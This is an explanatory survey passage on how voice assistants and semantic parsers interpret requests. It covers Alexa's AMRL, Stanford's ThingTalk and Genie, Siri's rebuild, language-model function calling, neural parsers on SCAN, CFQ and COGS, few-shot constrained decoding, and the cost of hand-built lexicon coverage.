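Amazon designed the Alexa Meaning Representation Language (AMRL) to give all these requests a common set of meanings. Kumar and colleagues describe its three main parts. Actions are things Alexa can do, such as calling or playing. Entities are the things it can act on, and properties are facts about them, such as a local business's address, opening hours and phone number.

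An action specifies which properties its object must have. The action for calling requires an object that Alexa can call, so it works with a restaurant or a friend but not with a song. A developer who adds a new type of thing with a phone number doesn't have to define calling again. OntoAgent and TRIPS restricted word meanings in a similar way, but Amazon based its version on what an assistant can do.

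With AMRL, both "turn on" sentences have the action ActivateAction. The meaning of "play Ray of Light by Madonna" looks roughly like this:

```
PlaybackAction
  object: MusicRecording
    name: "ray of light"
    byArtist: Musician
      name: "madonna"
```

The system can represent a request for an audiobook by keeping PlaybackAction and changing the type of the object. If the type is unclear, it can use a more general one. "Play Thriller" could mean the song or the album, so annotators label the object as a musical work and leave the choice for later. The labels can also carry over from one request to the next. After "play songs by Madonna", the "her" in "what's her address" can refer to the same singer.

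AMRL's basic concepts came from schema.org, a vocabulary that millions of websites use to label their content. Kollar and colleagues had not yet added a way to represent the scope of words like "every" and "some", a problem that Minimal Recursion Semantics was partly designed to handle. This gap probably mattered less for an assistant, since most people ask for one thing at a time.

### Checking the 77 percent

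Campagna, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Genie*, report that AMRL had 93 actions and 60 intents, and that the best published accuracy was 77 percent. These figures come from two different datasets, so combining them can easily mislead.

The 93 actions come from Kollar and colleagues' set of about 20,000 sentences, which also includes 448 types and 172 properties. Annotators built each sentence's meaning by hand in four stages, at 40 sentences an hour, so the whole set would take about 500 hours.

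The 60 intents and the accuracy come from *Multi-Task Learning for Parsing the Alexa Meaning Representation Language*, by Perera, Chung and colleagues, who used a simplified version of AMRL and about 350,000 sentences. An "intent" in their data combines an action with the type of its object, so playing a song and playing a book are two different intents. Their best parser got every part of the meaning right for 77.85 percent of test sentences, which Kollar and colleagues round to 78.

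Two actions, playing and searching, made up more than 97 percent of the training examples, so the score is very little guide to how well the parser handled anything else. Choosing the intent was easier than getting the details right. The parser chose the wrong intent about 6 percent of the time, so most of its wrong answers must have had the right intent and a mistake in the details.

Perera and colleagues found some support for the idea of sharing knowledge. They first trained on 2.8 million sentences with the older labels for domains and slots, and then on AMRL. This helped rare actions the most. The error rate for choosing the intent fell by 23 points for requests to go back to the previous item and by 12 points for requests to pause, but it rose by 6 points for browsing. The results for playing and searching hardly changed.

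The researchers also added a small hand-written check that rejected incompatible combinations of labels, which reduced the share of wrong answers by about one percentage point.

### ThingTalk and Genie

Researchers at Stanford took a different approach with an open-source assistant called Almond. They designed a small programming language, ThingTalk, and trained a neural network to translate requests directly into it. Every ThingTalk program has the same form: when something happens, get some data, then do something with it. For "get a cat picture and post it on Facebook", the program is essentially

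`now ⇒ @com.thecatapi.get() ⇒ @com.facebook.post_picture(picture_url = picture_url)`

The first part makes the program run immediately. The second fetches a picture, and the third passes its address to Facebook. A different first part could make the program wait until it rains or someone changes a file.

Campagna and colleagues argue that AMRL stays too close to the wording of a sentence. AMRL gives "find the Sharks game and find me a restaurant near it" and "find me a restaurant near the Sharks game" different meaning structures, while ThingTalk would turn both into the same program. Having one standard program for each task makes it simpler to check whether a parser's output is right. A standard order for the parts of a program also made learning easier. When the researchers shuffled the arguments in training, accuracy on their development data fell by almost five points.

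The difficulty was getting enough training data for a new language. Genie, the toolkit that Campagna and colleagues built for this, generates it from templates. One template pairs "when I modify a file in Dropbox" with the code for watching a Dropbox folder, and another pairs "send a Slack message" with the code for sending one. More general templates can join the two phrases in either order:

- "when I modify a file in Dropbox, send a Slack message"
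- "send a Slack message when I modify a file in Dropbox"

Both sentences come with the same program, so nobody has to annotate them. The researchers wrote 1,119 templates for Almond's 131 functions, plus 145 for combining them. Genie produced 1.7 million sentences from these templates. Online workers then rewrote a sample in more natural English, adding 24,451 sentences.

Wang, Berant and Liang's similar method was meant for narrow domains, where a program could list every short logical form. Almond's functions can combine into hundreds of thousands of programs, far too many to paraphrase, so Genie trains on the clumsy generated sentences as well as paraphrases.

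Genie also replaces names in the training sentences with others from a database of 7.8 million values. This matters for requests like "play Shake It Off" and "play Taylor Swift", which have the same grammar but need different functions, one for songs and one for artists. In a separate test on commands for the music service Spotify, it got 82 percent right, 31 percentage points more than a parser trained only on paraphrases without these additions.

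Campagna and colleagues had no records of real users' commands to test on. For one test set, they showed online workers a list of what Almond could do, took the list away and asked for commands that the workers would find useful. For another, they adapted descriptions that people had written for automatic rules on the website IFTTT, which links online services. These are the percentages of programs that were completely right:

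| Training data | Paraphrases with new combinations of functions | Workers' own commands | IFTTT descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated sentences only | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| Paraphrases only | 82 | 46 | 49 |
| Both | 87 | 62 | 63 |

A parser trained only on paraphrases scores very well in the first test and poorly in the others. An earlier version scored even higher on paraphrases of programs from its training data, at 95 percent, but only about 40 percent on more realistic commands. Writing a paraphrase differs from thinking up a request because the worker can already see from the original sentence what the assistant can do and how to divide up the task.

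The parser's main weakness was programs it had not seen in training. On the 1,480 commands in the development data, it got 77 percent right when training had included the same program, ignoring details such as names, and 30 percent when it had not. Vocabulary was part of the problem, because people use words like "autoreply" and "retweet" that each stand for a combination of steps, and a template writer has to anticipate them.

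On the same data, 96 percent of the outputs were valid programs and 82 percent used the right functions, but only 68 percent were completely right. So about one command in seven produced a program that called the right functions but had another mistake, such as a missing condition. Copying the wrong name or number from the sentence accounted for less than 1 percent.

### Siri and the six-week rebuild

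Siri began at SRI International, a research institute in California. Its founders designed it around "active ontologies", which attach processing rules to their concepts. In an ontology for restaurants, a rule attached to the cuisine concept could match the word "Thai" and pass it up to the restaurant search concept, whose rules would collect the other details and call a booking service. The ontology both stored knowledge and interpreted the request.

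Apple bought the company in 2010 and later used machine learning for much of Siri's language understanding. According to Fortune (2024), machine learning gave Siri its ability to understand spoken requests. The original design is therefore a poor guide to how Siri worked a decade later.

John Burkey, a former Apple engineer, gave the best-known account of maintaining Siri. He spent years working on the assistant, according to iPhone in Canada's *Ex-Apple Engineer Explains How Siri Fell Behind in AI Race* (2023). Burkey told *The New York Times* in March 2023 that adding some new phrases could mean rebuilding Siri's whole database, which took up to six weeks. Cult of Mac's *Former Apple engineer explains why Siri still sucks* concludes that Apple built Siri with the wrong system.

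This is one person's recollection, and it does not separate the time people spent writing phrases from the time computers spent rebuilding. Amazon's Alexa skills also used intents and word lists, but a new skill could be trained in minutes because each one was separate, so intents and word lists do not by themselves make rebuilding slow. If Burkey is right, much of Siri's trouble came from keeping everything in one large database that Apple had to rebuild as a whole.

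Management may also have mattered. In *Turmoil Behind Siri*, Tsai quotes The Information, which blamed "organizational dysfunction and a lack of ambition" in a report based on interviews with more than three dozen former Apple employees.

### How a language model calls a function

Function calling keeps the idea of an intent with slots but no longer needs sample sentences. To offer horoscopes to a language model, a developer could write this description:

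```
{
  "name": "get_horoscope",
  "description": "Returns the horoscope for one star sign on one day.",
  "parameters": {
    "sign": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Star sign in English, in lower case."
    },
    "date": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "YYYY-MM-DD. Use today if no day is given."
    }
  },
  "required": ["sign", "date"]
}
```

The assistant's program gives the model this description, the user's request and the current date. Suppose that on December 4, 2026 a user types, "My sister was born on August 3. What's in store for her tomorrow?" The model should produce

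`{"name": "get_horoscope", "arguments": {"sign": "leo", "date": "2026-12-05"}}`

At this point, the model has only written text. The assistant's program checks that the function exists and that the arguments have the right form, then runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes a reply for the user or calls another function. Some systems also restrict what the model can write so that every call has a valid form.

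The user never mentioned a horoscope or a star sign. To handle this request, the developer of the 2017 skill would have needed an extra slot for birthdays, code to convert a birthday into a sign, and sample sentences about what is "in store" for someone. A language model has already learned these connections from its training text.

| Part | Alexa skill, 2017 | Function calling |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the action | Written by hand | Written by hand |
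| Arguments and their types | Written by hand | Written by hand |
| Explanation of what the action does | Not needed for understanding requests | Written by hand, in ordinary English |
| Sample sentences | Written by hand | Usually none |
| Synonyms and lists of values | Written by hand or supplied by Amazon | Mostly learned in general training |
| Grammar | Generated from the sample sentences | None |
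| Permissions | Written by hand | Written by hand |
| Code that carries out the action | Written by hand | Written by hand |

Writing function descriptions is a new kind of knowledge engineering. "Use today if no day is given" serves as a rule, although a model may occasionally fail to follow it. If two functions have vague descriptions, such as "gets a forecast" for both the weather and a horoscope, the model may choose the wrong one.

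The program around the model has to enforce permissions, because telling the model to be careful in a function's description is not enough. Calling a horoscope function by mistake does no harm, but an assistant may also have functions that unlock a door or send money. Before running a function, the program should check that the user is allowed to use it and, for serious actions, ask for confirmation.

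The model may choose the wrong function, leave out an argument, invent a value that the user never gave, or call a function when it should have asked a question. Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. A check against a list of star signs would reject "dragon", but it would accept "virgo" for someone born on August 3, whose sign is Leo. In Genie's results, too, far more programs were valid than correct.

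An assistant that calls functions can still need a step similar to choosing a domain. If each of Alexa's 25,000 skills had just one function with a 100-word description, the descriptions would total 2.5 million words, which is impractical to include with every request. A large assistant therefore needs to select a few relevant functions before the model chooses among them. If that selection omits the right function, the model cannot choose it, and the effect is the same as choosing the wrong domain in 2017.

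### Rebuilding the assistants

All three large assistants have moved to language models. Google started early, and by June 2024, according to Fortune, its Gemini chatbot was "taking over from Assistant" on Android phones. Amazon announced Alexa+ in early 2025, and PYMNTS's *Apple’s Siri* says it has generative AI and can act as an agent, meaning it can carry out tasks in several steps.

Apple took longer. Siri was for the time being "an unfinished hybrid of its old and new systems", according to a Bloomberg report relayed by AppleInsider (*Siri may only get minor Apple Intelligence improvements before iOS 19*). In June 2025, the company acknowledged that the new version wasn't ready (Liedtke, *Apple admits it’s not ready to roll out Siri AI*, 2025). A year later it announced a complete replacement, Siri AI, built through a partnership with Google (Axios, *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and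 2 years too late*, 2026).

Apple (2026) says that Siri AI uses language models on the user's device and on Apple's servers. A system orchestrator connects it to an index of the user's own data and to an "App Toolbox". The name suggests a collection of functions for the model to call, though Apple's announcement doesn't go into detail. App developers still describe in code what their apps can do, using an Apple framework called App Intents, which keeps the older term "intent".

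Apple released the new operating systems on September 14, 2026 and added more languages for Siri AI on October 26. Siri AI was still officially in beta in November.

### What improved

The clearest gains are in requests that intents and slots handled badly. A reviewer for Techlicious asked Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked what other alarms were set around that time. Siri listed two, at 7:33 and 7:36, and turned them on when the reviewer asked for "those" too. MacStories found that Siri could often carry out several requests in one go, such as setting multiple timers. Kollar and colleagues had designed AMRL partly for requests like these.

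General reviews were mostly good. The technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests after the release and called the new Siri "a life changer". Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, agreed that it works well, though not perfectly, but reported struggling to remember to use it after years of learning not to.

Part of Siri's advantage comes from its connections to apps. Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)*, quotes a review by Federico Viticci, who thought Siri's language models were worse than its competitors'. Viticci came to like Siri anyway because it could do things in Apple's apps that no other company's assistant could. Once several companies have models that understand ordinary requests, the functions an assistant is allowed to call can matter more than small differences in understanding.

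### What got slower

Simple commands got worse for some users. In *4 Disadvantages Of Using The New Siri (And How To Switch Back)*, Wirth (2026) reports that turning on lights and setting reminders took at least twice as long as before, and that dozens of commands tried in airplane mode all failed. In *Siri is broken*, davep (2026) describes using Siri mainly to set timers and reminders on a watch. The old version did this almost instantly. The new one took about 20 seconds when it worked, and more often it failed.

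These are individual experiences, and Wirth describes the claim about speed as anecdotal. A writer for 9to5Mac had similar trouble on a watch during the summer and found that a late test version fixed it, although a reader replied that responses were still slow. The evidence about working offline is stronger, because Tsai also quotes an Ars Technica review in which most requests to Siri on a Mac failed without an internet connection. According to the same review, users can turn off Siri AI and go back to the old system, now called "Siri Classic".

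Howard Oakley, another reviewer Tsai quotes, estimates that the new models also take up between 10 and 30 gigabytes on a Mac, and probably close to 30.

Wirth suspects that the delay comes from sending each request to Apple's servers before the phone can act on it, but has no proof. Whatever the cause, a small hand-written recognizer can handle commands like "set a timer for ten minutes" on the device. Alexa's skills kit already combined an exact recognizer with trained models in 2017. An assistant could do the same with a language model, using the recognizer only when it matches the whole sentence. "Set a timer for ten minutes" would then run at once, even offline, while "set a timer for ten minutes less than last time" would go to the language model.

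## Neural networks that produce logical forms without a lexicon

By 2016, researchers were training neural networks to translate sentences directly into logical forms. In *Language to Logical Form with Neural Attention*, Dong and Lapata (2016) treated the task like translation between two human languages. Their network learned from sentences paired with logical forms, without a list of word meanings or rules for combining them.

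### One symbol at a time

The design has two connected networks. The encoder reads the question word by word and produces a list of numbers for each word, which also reflects the words before it. The decoder then writes the logical form one symbol at a time. At each step, it gives a probability to every symbol it could write next, based on the question and on what it has written so far. The probability of a whole logical form is the product of these:

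`p(logical form) = p(symbol 1) × p(symbol 2) × … × p(last symbol)`

A simplified logical form for "What is the population of Iowa?" is `population(iowa)`. The decoder outputs `population`, an opening bracket, `iowa`, a closing bracket and an end marker. It treats brackets like any other symbol, so it has to learn from examples to close them. Dong and Lapata also built a version whose brackets always match, because it generates the outermost level first, with a placeholder for each bracketed part, and then fills in the placeholders.

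Like Mei and colleagues' route-following network, the decoder weights each word of the question by its relevance at every step, which is called attention:

`weight(k) = exp(hₖ · s) / Σ exp(hⱼ · s)`

Here hₖ is the list of numbers for word k, and s is a similar list for the decoder's current state. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose this gives 3 for "Iowa" and 0 for the other five words. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(0) is 1, "Iowa" gets a weight of 20.1 / 25.1, or 0.80, and the decoder relies mainly on that word to choose its next symbol. Attention partly replaces a lexicon, but it has no entry for "population" that an engineer could correct.

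Names are hard for these networks to learn because most are rare. About 92 percent of the city names in the GeoQuery training data appear fewer than four times, too few for the network to learn a symbol for each. Dong and Lapata replace names and numbers with labels, so "jobs with a salary of 40000" becomes "jobs with a salary of num0", and restore the originals afterwards. Without this step, their basic network's accuracy on GeoQuery fell from 84.6 to 68.6 percent. Jia and Liang (2016), in *Data Recombination for Neural Semantic Parsing*, instead let the decoder copy a word from the question whenever that is more probable than any symbol on its list. Copying raised their accuracy from 74.6 to 85.0 percent.

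### Level with the grammars

Both teams also used ATIS, a collection of over 5,000 requests to a flight database, such as "dallas to san francisco leaving after 4 in the afternoon please". These are the percentages of test questions each parser got right:

| Parser | GeoQuery | ATIS |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier CCG parser on each set | 89.0 | 84.6 |
| Dong and Lapata, basic network | 84.6 | 84.2 |
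| Dong and Lapata, outermost level first | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| Jia and Liang, with copying | 85.0 | 76.3 |
| Jia and Liang, with copying and recombined examples | 89.3 | 83.3 |

The neural parsers roughly equalled the best grammar-based ones. On 280 test questions, the difference between 89.3 and 89.0 is a single question, and the scoring methods varied slightly. Liang and colleagues' parser, with 22 words defined by hand, still had the highest GeoQuery score at 91.1.

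The networks needed much less tailoring. Dong and Lapata used the same program for GeoQuery, ATIS and a set of questions about job advertisements, even though the logical forms were in two languages. Some word lists remained, such as the existing list Jia and Liang used for ATIS, which connects phrases like "kennedy airport" with codes like `jfk`.

Accuracy improved much more on Wang, Berant and Liang's eight "overnight" subject areas, from 58.8 percent with the original parser to 77.5 percent with Jia and Liang's best network.

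### Training on recombined examples

Jia and Liang improved their network by adding training examples that reflect some of the rules of a grammar. A program takes "what states border texas?" with its logical form and replaces Texas in both with a blank for any state. It can then fill the blank with Ohio to produce a new question and its correct logical form. It can also insert a whole phrase, such as "states border texas", into a question about "the highest mountain in" some place.

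These templates form a small grammar, but the network does the parsing. Wong's WASP used its learned grammar as the parser, so it could not handle a question that the grammar did not cover. Jia and Liang's grammar needs only to produce correct examples, and the network can still attempt a question that no template fits.

Another method joins unrelated questions end to end and joins their logical forms in the same order. This makes the examples longer and harder, though it teaches the network nothing about what phrases mean. On ATIS, swapping names alone raised accuracy from 76.3 to 79.9 percent, and joining three questions alone raised it to 77.5. Doing both raised it to 83.3, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined.

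### Learning "jump" but not "jump twice"

The GeoQuery test questions resemble the training questions, so answering them correctly is weak evidence that a network has learned a general rule. Lee and colleagues warn that neural parsers tend to be worse than rule-based ones at using the logical structure of language. Researchers tested this directly with three sets of artificial sentences. Each set has an ordinary test, with sentences like those in training, and a harder test, with sentences that combine familiar parts in new ways.

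| Test set | In training | In the harder test | Ordinary test (%) | Harder test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | "jump", "walk twice" | "jump twice" | 99.8 | 1.2 |
| CFQ | "Who directed Inception?", "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" | "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" | 97–99 | 15–19 |
| COGS | "A hedgehog ate the cake" | "The baby liked the hedgehog" | 96–99 | 16–35 |

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. The network must translate each command into a sequence of actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. In the "jump" test, training includes "jump" only by itself, but includes every kind of command for walking, running and looking. A grammar can translate "jump twice" with one entry for "jump" and one rule that "twice" repeats whatever comes before it. The best network they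 tried got 1.2 percent of the new "jump" commands right.

The network did much better in the same experiment with "turn left", scoring 90.3 percent at best. The action of turning left also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had been trained on it in many sequences. It still made odd mistakes. For example, it could handle "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", though no person who understood the longer command would get the shorter one wrong.

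Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the "jump" test may be too hard, because nothing in training indicates that jumping is the same kind of action as walking. They added some longer commands with "jump" to the training data. With eight of these, the network got 38.3 percent of the rest right, and with 32 it got 88.4 percent. The network could learn the pattern, but it needed many examples, while a grammar needs only one entry for "jump".

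### CFQ and COGS

CFQ has 239,357 questions about films, companies and people, each with a database query. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, divided them so that training and test sets use nearly the same words and rules in similar proportions, but in combinations that differ as much as possible. They measured the difference with

`divergence = 1 − Σ p(k)^0.1 × q(k)^0.9`

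where p(k) is the share of combination k in training and q(k) its share in the test. If all the shares are equal, the sum is 1 and the divergence is 0. If the two sets have no combinations in common, the divergence is 1. The small exponent on p(k) means that it matters mostly whether a combination occurs in training at all. One that makes up 10 percent of the test but only 1 percent of training still adds 0.079 to the sum, compared with 0.1 if it were equally common in both.

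With a random division, which has a divergence of 0, all three networks scored above 97 percent. At a divergence of about 0.7, none reached 20 percent, even with some 96,000 training questions. The networks often left out part of the question. For example, when asked about someone who "executive produced and edited" several films, the best network ignored "executive produced".

COGS separates new uses of words from new sentence structures. In Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, the logical form of "A hedgehog ate the cake" is

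`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

The numbers are word positions, counting from zero, and the star marks a noun with "the". Of the 21 kinds of test, 18 put a known word into a known structure, such as the hedgehog that becomes an object. The networks managed some of these. The other three require a new structure. In one of them, the training sentences include "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where "the cake on the plate" is the object, but the test has "The cake on the table burned", where a phrase of this kind is the subject. All the networks scored at or near zero on these three tests, and making one network five times larger did not help.

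Part of the failure may come from the notation. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that incidental details of the logical forms have a large effect on COGS scores, so a network might get the meaning right and still be marked wrong. But wrong position numbers explain very few of the errors on deeply nested sentences. Kim and Linzen found that only 0.5 percent of the incorrect outputs for these sentences were correct apart from the position numbers, while about 90 percent ended too early.

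These tests are the strongest evidence for grammars over neural networks. Kim and Linzen point out that a rule-based system such as Boxer can handle new combinations by design. However, programs with hand-written rules generated all the sentences in SCAN, CFQ and COGS, which makes the sentences ideal for another rule-based system and more regular than the questions people type into a computer.

### A grammar with a neural network in reserve

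Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, tested a grammar-based parser and a neural network on both kinds of material. The network was T5, which Google had trained on a large amount of general text and which the researchers then trained further on each task.

A program derived the grammar from the training examples. It begins with one rule per example, which covers those examples perfectly and nothing else. It then looks for general rules that make several specific ones unnecessary. From commands like "walk thrice" and "run thrice", it can derive a rule that "X thrice" means X X X. The aim is to minimize

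`length = size of the rules + Σ log₂(all derivations / correct derivations)`

where the sum covers the training examples. The first term favours short grammars. The second penalizes ambiguity, because if only half of an example's derivations are correct, the length grows by one. A neural network scores the derivations when the grammar allows more than one.

The third system in this table uses the grammar's answer when there is one and T5's otherwise. The figures are percentages, and T5 is the smaller of the two versions they tested:

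| Test | Grammar | T5 | Grammar, then T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new commands with "jump" | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| SCAN, longer commands | 100 | 14.4 | 100 |
| SCAN, very different combinations | 100 | 15.4 | 100 |
| GeoQuery, standard test | 76.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| GeoQuery, longer questions | 37.4 | 39.1 | 52.2 |
| GeoQuery, very different combinations | 41.1 | 54.3 | 56.6 |

The grammar solved SCAN completely, but T5 did better on questions that people had written, even when those questions combined familiar parts in new ways, which should favor a grammar. In the last row, the grammar answered only 43.7 percent of the questions, though 94.1 percent of those answers were right. So the rules generalized to new combinations, but people's wording often didn't match them.

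Pretraining on general English text had also solved the "jump" problem by 2020. Lake and Baroni had trained their networks from scratch, whereas T5, which had been pretrained on a large amount of English, got 99.5 percent of the same commands right. T5 still failed on longer commands, and a version with over ten times as many parameters did no better.

The combined system works like Packard's entry in the robot contest, which used hand-written rules first and a trained parser when they failed. It depends on the grammar covering a useful share of the questions. For a collection that requires queries in SQL, a common database language, the grammar covered at most 1.5 percent, because SQL queries are structured so differently from English questions.

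### Breaking the sentence down first

By 2022, language models could do well on all three artificial tests. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) built on a method of Zhou and colleagues that splits a problem into easier ones. For the SCAN command "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model first produces a list of shorter commands: "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It translates these in order, with its earlier answers included in the input each time. With only 14 translation examples, this method got 99.7 percent of the SCAN test right.

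CFQ and COGS need more preparation because their sentences are harder to split. Drozdov and colleagues prompt the model to find the clauses, then the noun phrases and verb phrases, until it has a tree for the whole sentence. A program then selects examples that contain similar phrases. Finally, the model translates a series of simpler sentences that leads up to the original. For a question about something "produced by an art director" whom two companies employed, it can translate the part about the art director before adding the companies.

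This method scored 95 percent on CFQ's new combinations, using about 1 percent of the training questions. Keysers and colleagues' networks had scored under 20 percent, and the best specialized system had scored just under 91 percent. On COGS, the method scored 99.2 percent.

The early failures therefore did not reveal a permanent limit of neural networks. But the later systems had several kinds of help. The language model had almost certainly read sentences with "hedgehog" as an object before it saw any COGS example. The researchers used their own knowledge of English grammar to write the prompts for splitting sentences, and chose 89 COGS examples by hand to cover different types of verb. They also used a version of the COGS logical forms without position numbers. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues in its title for a parser that follows the structure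 of the sentence. Drozdov and colleagues' method is partly consistent with this view, since the language model has to parse the sentence this way before translating it.

Researchers were still working on the problem in 2025 and 2026. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) notes that many methods now score almost perfectly on SCAN and COGS but need either extra training data or special network designs that nobody has shown to work more widely. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) uses the same two tests to argue that more varied training data can be enough for transformers, the standard network behind language models.

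The tests have also become harder. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) describes SLOG as the current standard test for new sentence structures. SLOG keeps the COGS training sentences but tests 17 kinds of new structure instead of three. Its test sentences include relative clauses and questions with words like "what", neither of which appears in training.

*Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) still calls large language models unreliable with new combinations, but only as background, and its experiments concern COGS. A parser that learns everything from COGS's 24,155 training examples faces a different problem from a current language model interpreting a request to move a meeting.

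### Examples in a prompt instead of a training set

Language models also reduced the number of examples that a developer needs. In *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3, then the largest language model easily available to outside developers. For each new question, their program picks up to 20 similar questions from a collection of 200 and puts them in the model's input with their correct outputs. The model then produces the output for the new question, with no further training.

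Shin and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 was better at writing English than database queries, so they had it rewrite each question in a fixed, slightly clumsy form of English. For the question "how long is the weekly standup", the prompt might include the example "when is the weekly standup", rewritten as "start time of weekly standup". The hand-written grammar that Wang, Berant and Liang had used to generate training data then converted GPT-3's output into a query.

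GPT-3 answered an average of 76.5 percent of questions correctly across the eight "overnight" subjects, with 200 examples per subject. An earlier neural parser scored 61.7 percent with the same number of examples and 80.2 percent with all the training data, which ranged from 640 to 3,535 examples per subject. GPT-3 did worse with 20 examples, but still answered 69 percent correctly on a smaller test.

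The correct output was often among the model's highest-ranked candidates. On calendar questions, it was in the top five 98 percent of the time. A developer could therefore collect more training data quickly by having people pick the correct output from a short list instead of writing it.

### Ruling out invalid symbols

Shin and colleagues also used the grammar to restrict what the model could write. Here is how this works with a grammar of three rules for a toy robot:

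```
Command → drop(Thing)
Thing   → red(Thing)
Thing   → cube
```

Suppose that the user types "drop the red cube". Before each step, a program works out which symbols could still lead to a valid command:

| Written so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | `drop(` |
| `drop(` | `red(` or `cube` |
| `drop(red(` | `red(` or `cube` |
| `drop(red(cube` | `)` |
| `drop(red(cube)` | `)` |
| `drop(red(cube))` | End |

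After `drop(`, a model trained mainly on English might give "the" a probability of 0.5, `red(` 0.3 and `cube` 0.1, with the remaining 0.1 spread over other symbols. The program sets the probability of every symbol that is not allowed to zero and scales up the rest:

`new p(s) = p(s) / (total p of the allowed symbols)`

This gives `red(` a probability of 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75, and `cube` 0.25. The model can no longer write "the", which was originally the most probable option.

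Every finished output is a valid command, though the model could in theory keep writing `red(` until it hits a length limit. A valid command can still have the wrong meaning. `drop(cube)` is as valid as `drop(red(cube))`, but with a blue cube on the table it could make the robot drop the wrong thing.

Restricting the output to the grammar can hide a mistake. Suppose the grammar has no symbol for a ball and no rule for refusing a request. If the user types "drop the ball", the model has to produce a command to drop a cube. Without the restriction, it might produce `drop(ball)`, which the executor would reject. A developer can avoid this by adding a rule for requests that the robot cannot carry out.

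The restriction made a large difference to GPT-3. These are average percentages of correct answers on a sample of the questions:

| GPT-3's output | Clumsy English | Database query |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted to valid expressions | 77 | 66 |
| Unrestricted | 63 | 51 |

Some of the difference may come from the search method. The restricted version kept ten candidate outputs at each step, while the unrestricted one kept only the best symbol. The restriction mattered much less for BART, a smaller network that the researchers trained further on the 200 examples, presumably because BART had already learned from them what a valid output looks like. The restriction added about four points for English and two for queries.

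*Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code* (2021) continued this work with models trained on program code as well as English. Code contains many expressions with nested brackets and named functions, so logical forms are closer to what these models were trained on.

### Giving a language model the meaning of a sentence

A formal analysis of meaning could also serve as a language model's input instead of its output. Researchers have tried this with Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a sentence as a graph of concepts. "The boy cannot go" and "it is not possible for the boy to go" have the same AMR, which in simplified form is

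```
(p / possible
   :polarity -
   :ARG1 (g / go
            :ARG0 (b / boy)))
```

The minus sign means "not", `ARG1` is what is not possible, and `ARG0` is the one who would go. In principle, this could help a model by showing who does what to whom.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, tested the idea on five language tasks by having models reason from an AMR before answering. Using the AMR generally did more harm than good. The researchers could not easily predict which inputs it would help, but errors tended to involve names and multi-word expressions. For example, an AMR that represented "kick the bucket" as an act of kicking could mislead a model that would otherwise have recognized the idiom. Models also made errors in getting from the AMR to the final answer.

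*You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator* (2023) found that language models up to GPT-4 could reproduce the AMR format and often identified the main event and its participants, but produced almost no fully correct AMRs. Newer models might do better, but they are harder to test because, as *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?* (2025) warns, many models may have seen the standard collection of hand-made AMRs during training.

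An AMR adds no information to the original sentence and leaves some out, which makes the result of Jin and colleagues less surprising. For example, "the dog", "a dog" and "dogs" can all have the same AMR. A program that cannot read English needs such an analysis before it can act, but a language model can use the original sentence directly.

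## The cost of coverage and the explanations for the decline of hand-built systems

A language model can work from the original sentence because it has already learned most of the words people use. People had to write every entry in a hand-built lexicon, and a parser often returned nothing if a single word in the sentence had no entry. Broad coverage therefore took a lot of labor, which many researchers blame for the decline of hand-built systems.

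### One gap in a sentence

Suppose a lexicon covers a share c of the words in a text, counting every occurrence, and the uncovered words occur at random. The probability that it covers every word of an n-word sentence is then `cⁿ`.

| Words covered | Eight-word sentences fully covered | Twenty-word sentences fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 82% |
| 95% | 66% | 36% |

A lexicon that lacks one word in twenty therefore fails on a third of short sentences and nearly two thirds of longer ones.

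Closing the gap takes a great many entries, because most words are rare. Zipf's law, a rough rule about word frequencies, says that the tenth most common word in a language occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often. If a language had 100,000 words and followed this rule exactly, a lexicon of the k most common words would cover this share of a text:

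`share(k) = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100,000)`

| Words in the lexicon | Share of the text covered | Eight-word sentences fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 18% |
| 50,000 | 94% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

Each doubling of the lexicon adds about six percentage points to the share of the text it covers, so a gain that takes 1,000 new entries for a 1,000-word lexicon takes 50,000 for a 50,000-word one. Builders can reduce this work by having a program guess at unknown words, as the English Resource Grammar (ERG) does for nouns and names, but guessing a word's part of speech does not supply its meaning.

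In practice, the formula overestimates how many sentences the gaps spoil, because rare words tend to occur together. A sentence about sailing that has one unknown word probably has another. If 100 eight-word sentences contained 40 unknown words scattered at random, about 34 sentences would be spoiled, but if the unknown words always came two to a sentence, only 20 would be.

The assumption that every word carries the same independent risk of failure is too simple, because long sentences also use constructions that short ones rarely need. The ERG covered about three quarters of newspaper sentences with 41 to 50 words. Under that assumption, it should have failed on about 3 percent of five-word sentences, but it failed on none. Gaps also repeat from one sentence to the next because people have habits of phrasing, as the ERG's drop in coverage in the robot contest showed.

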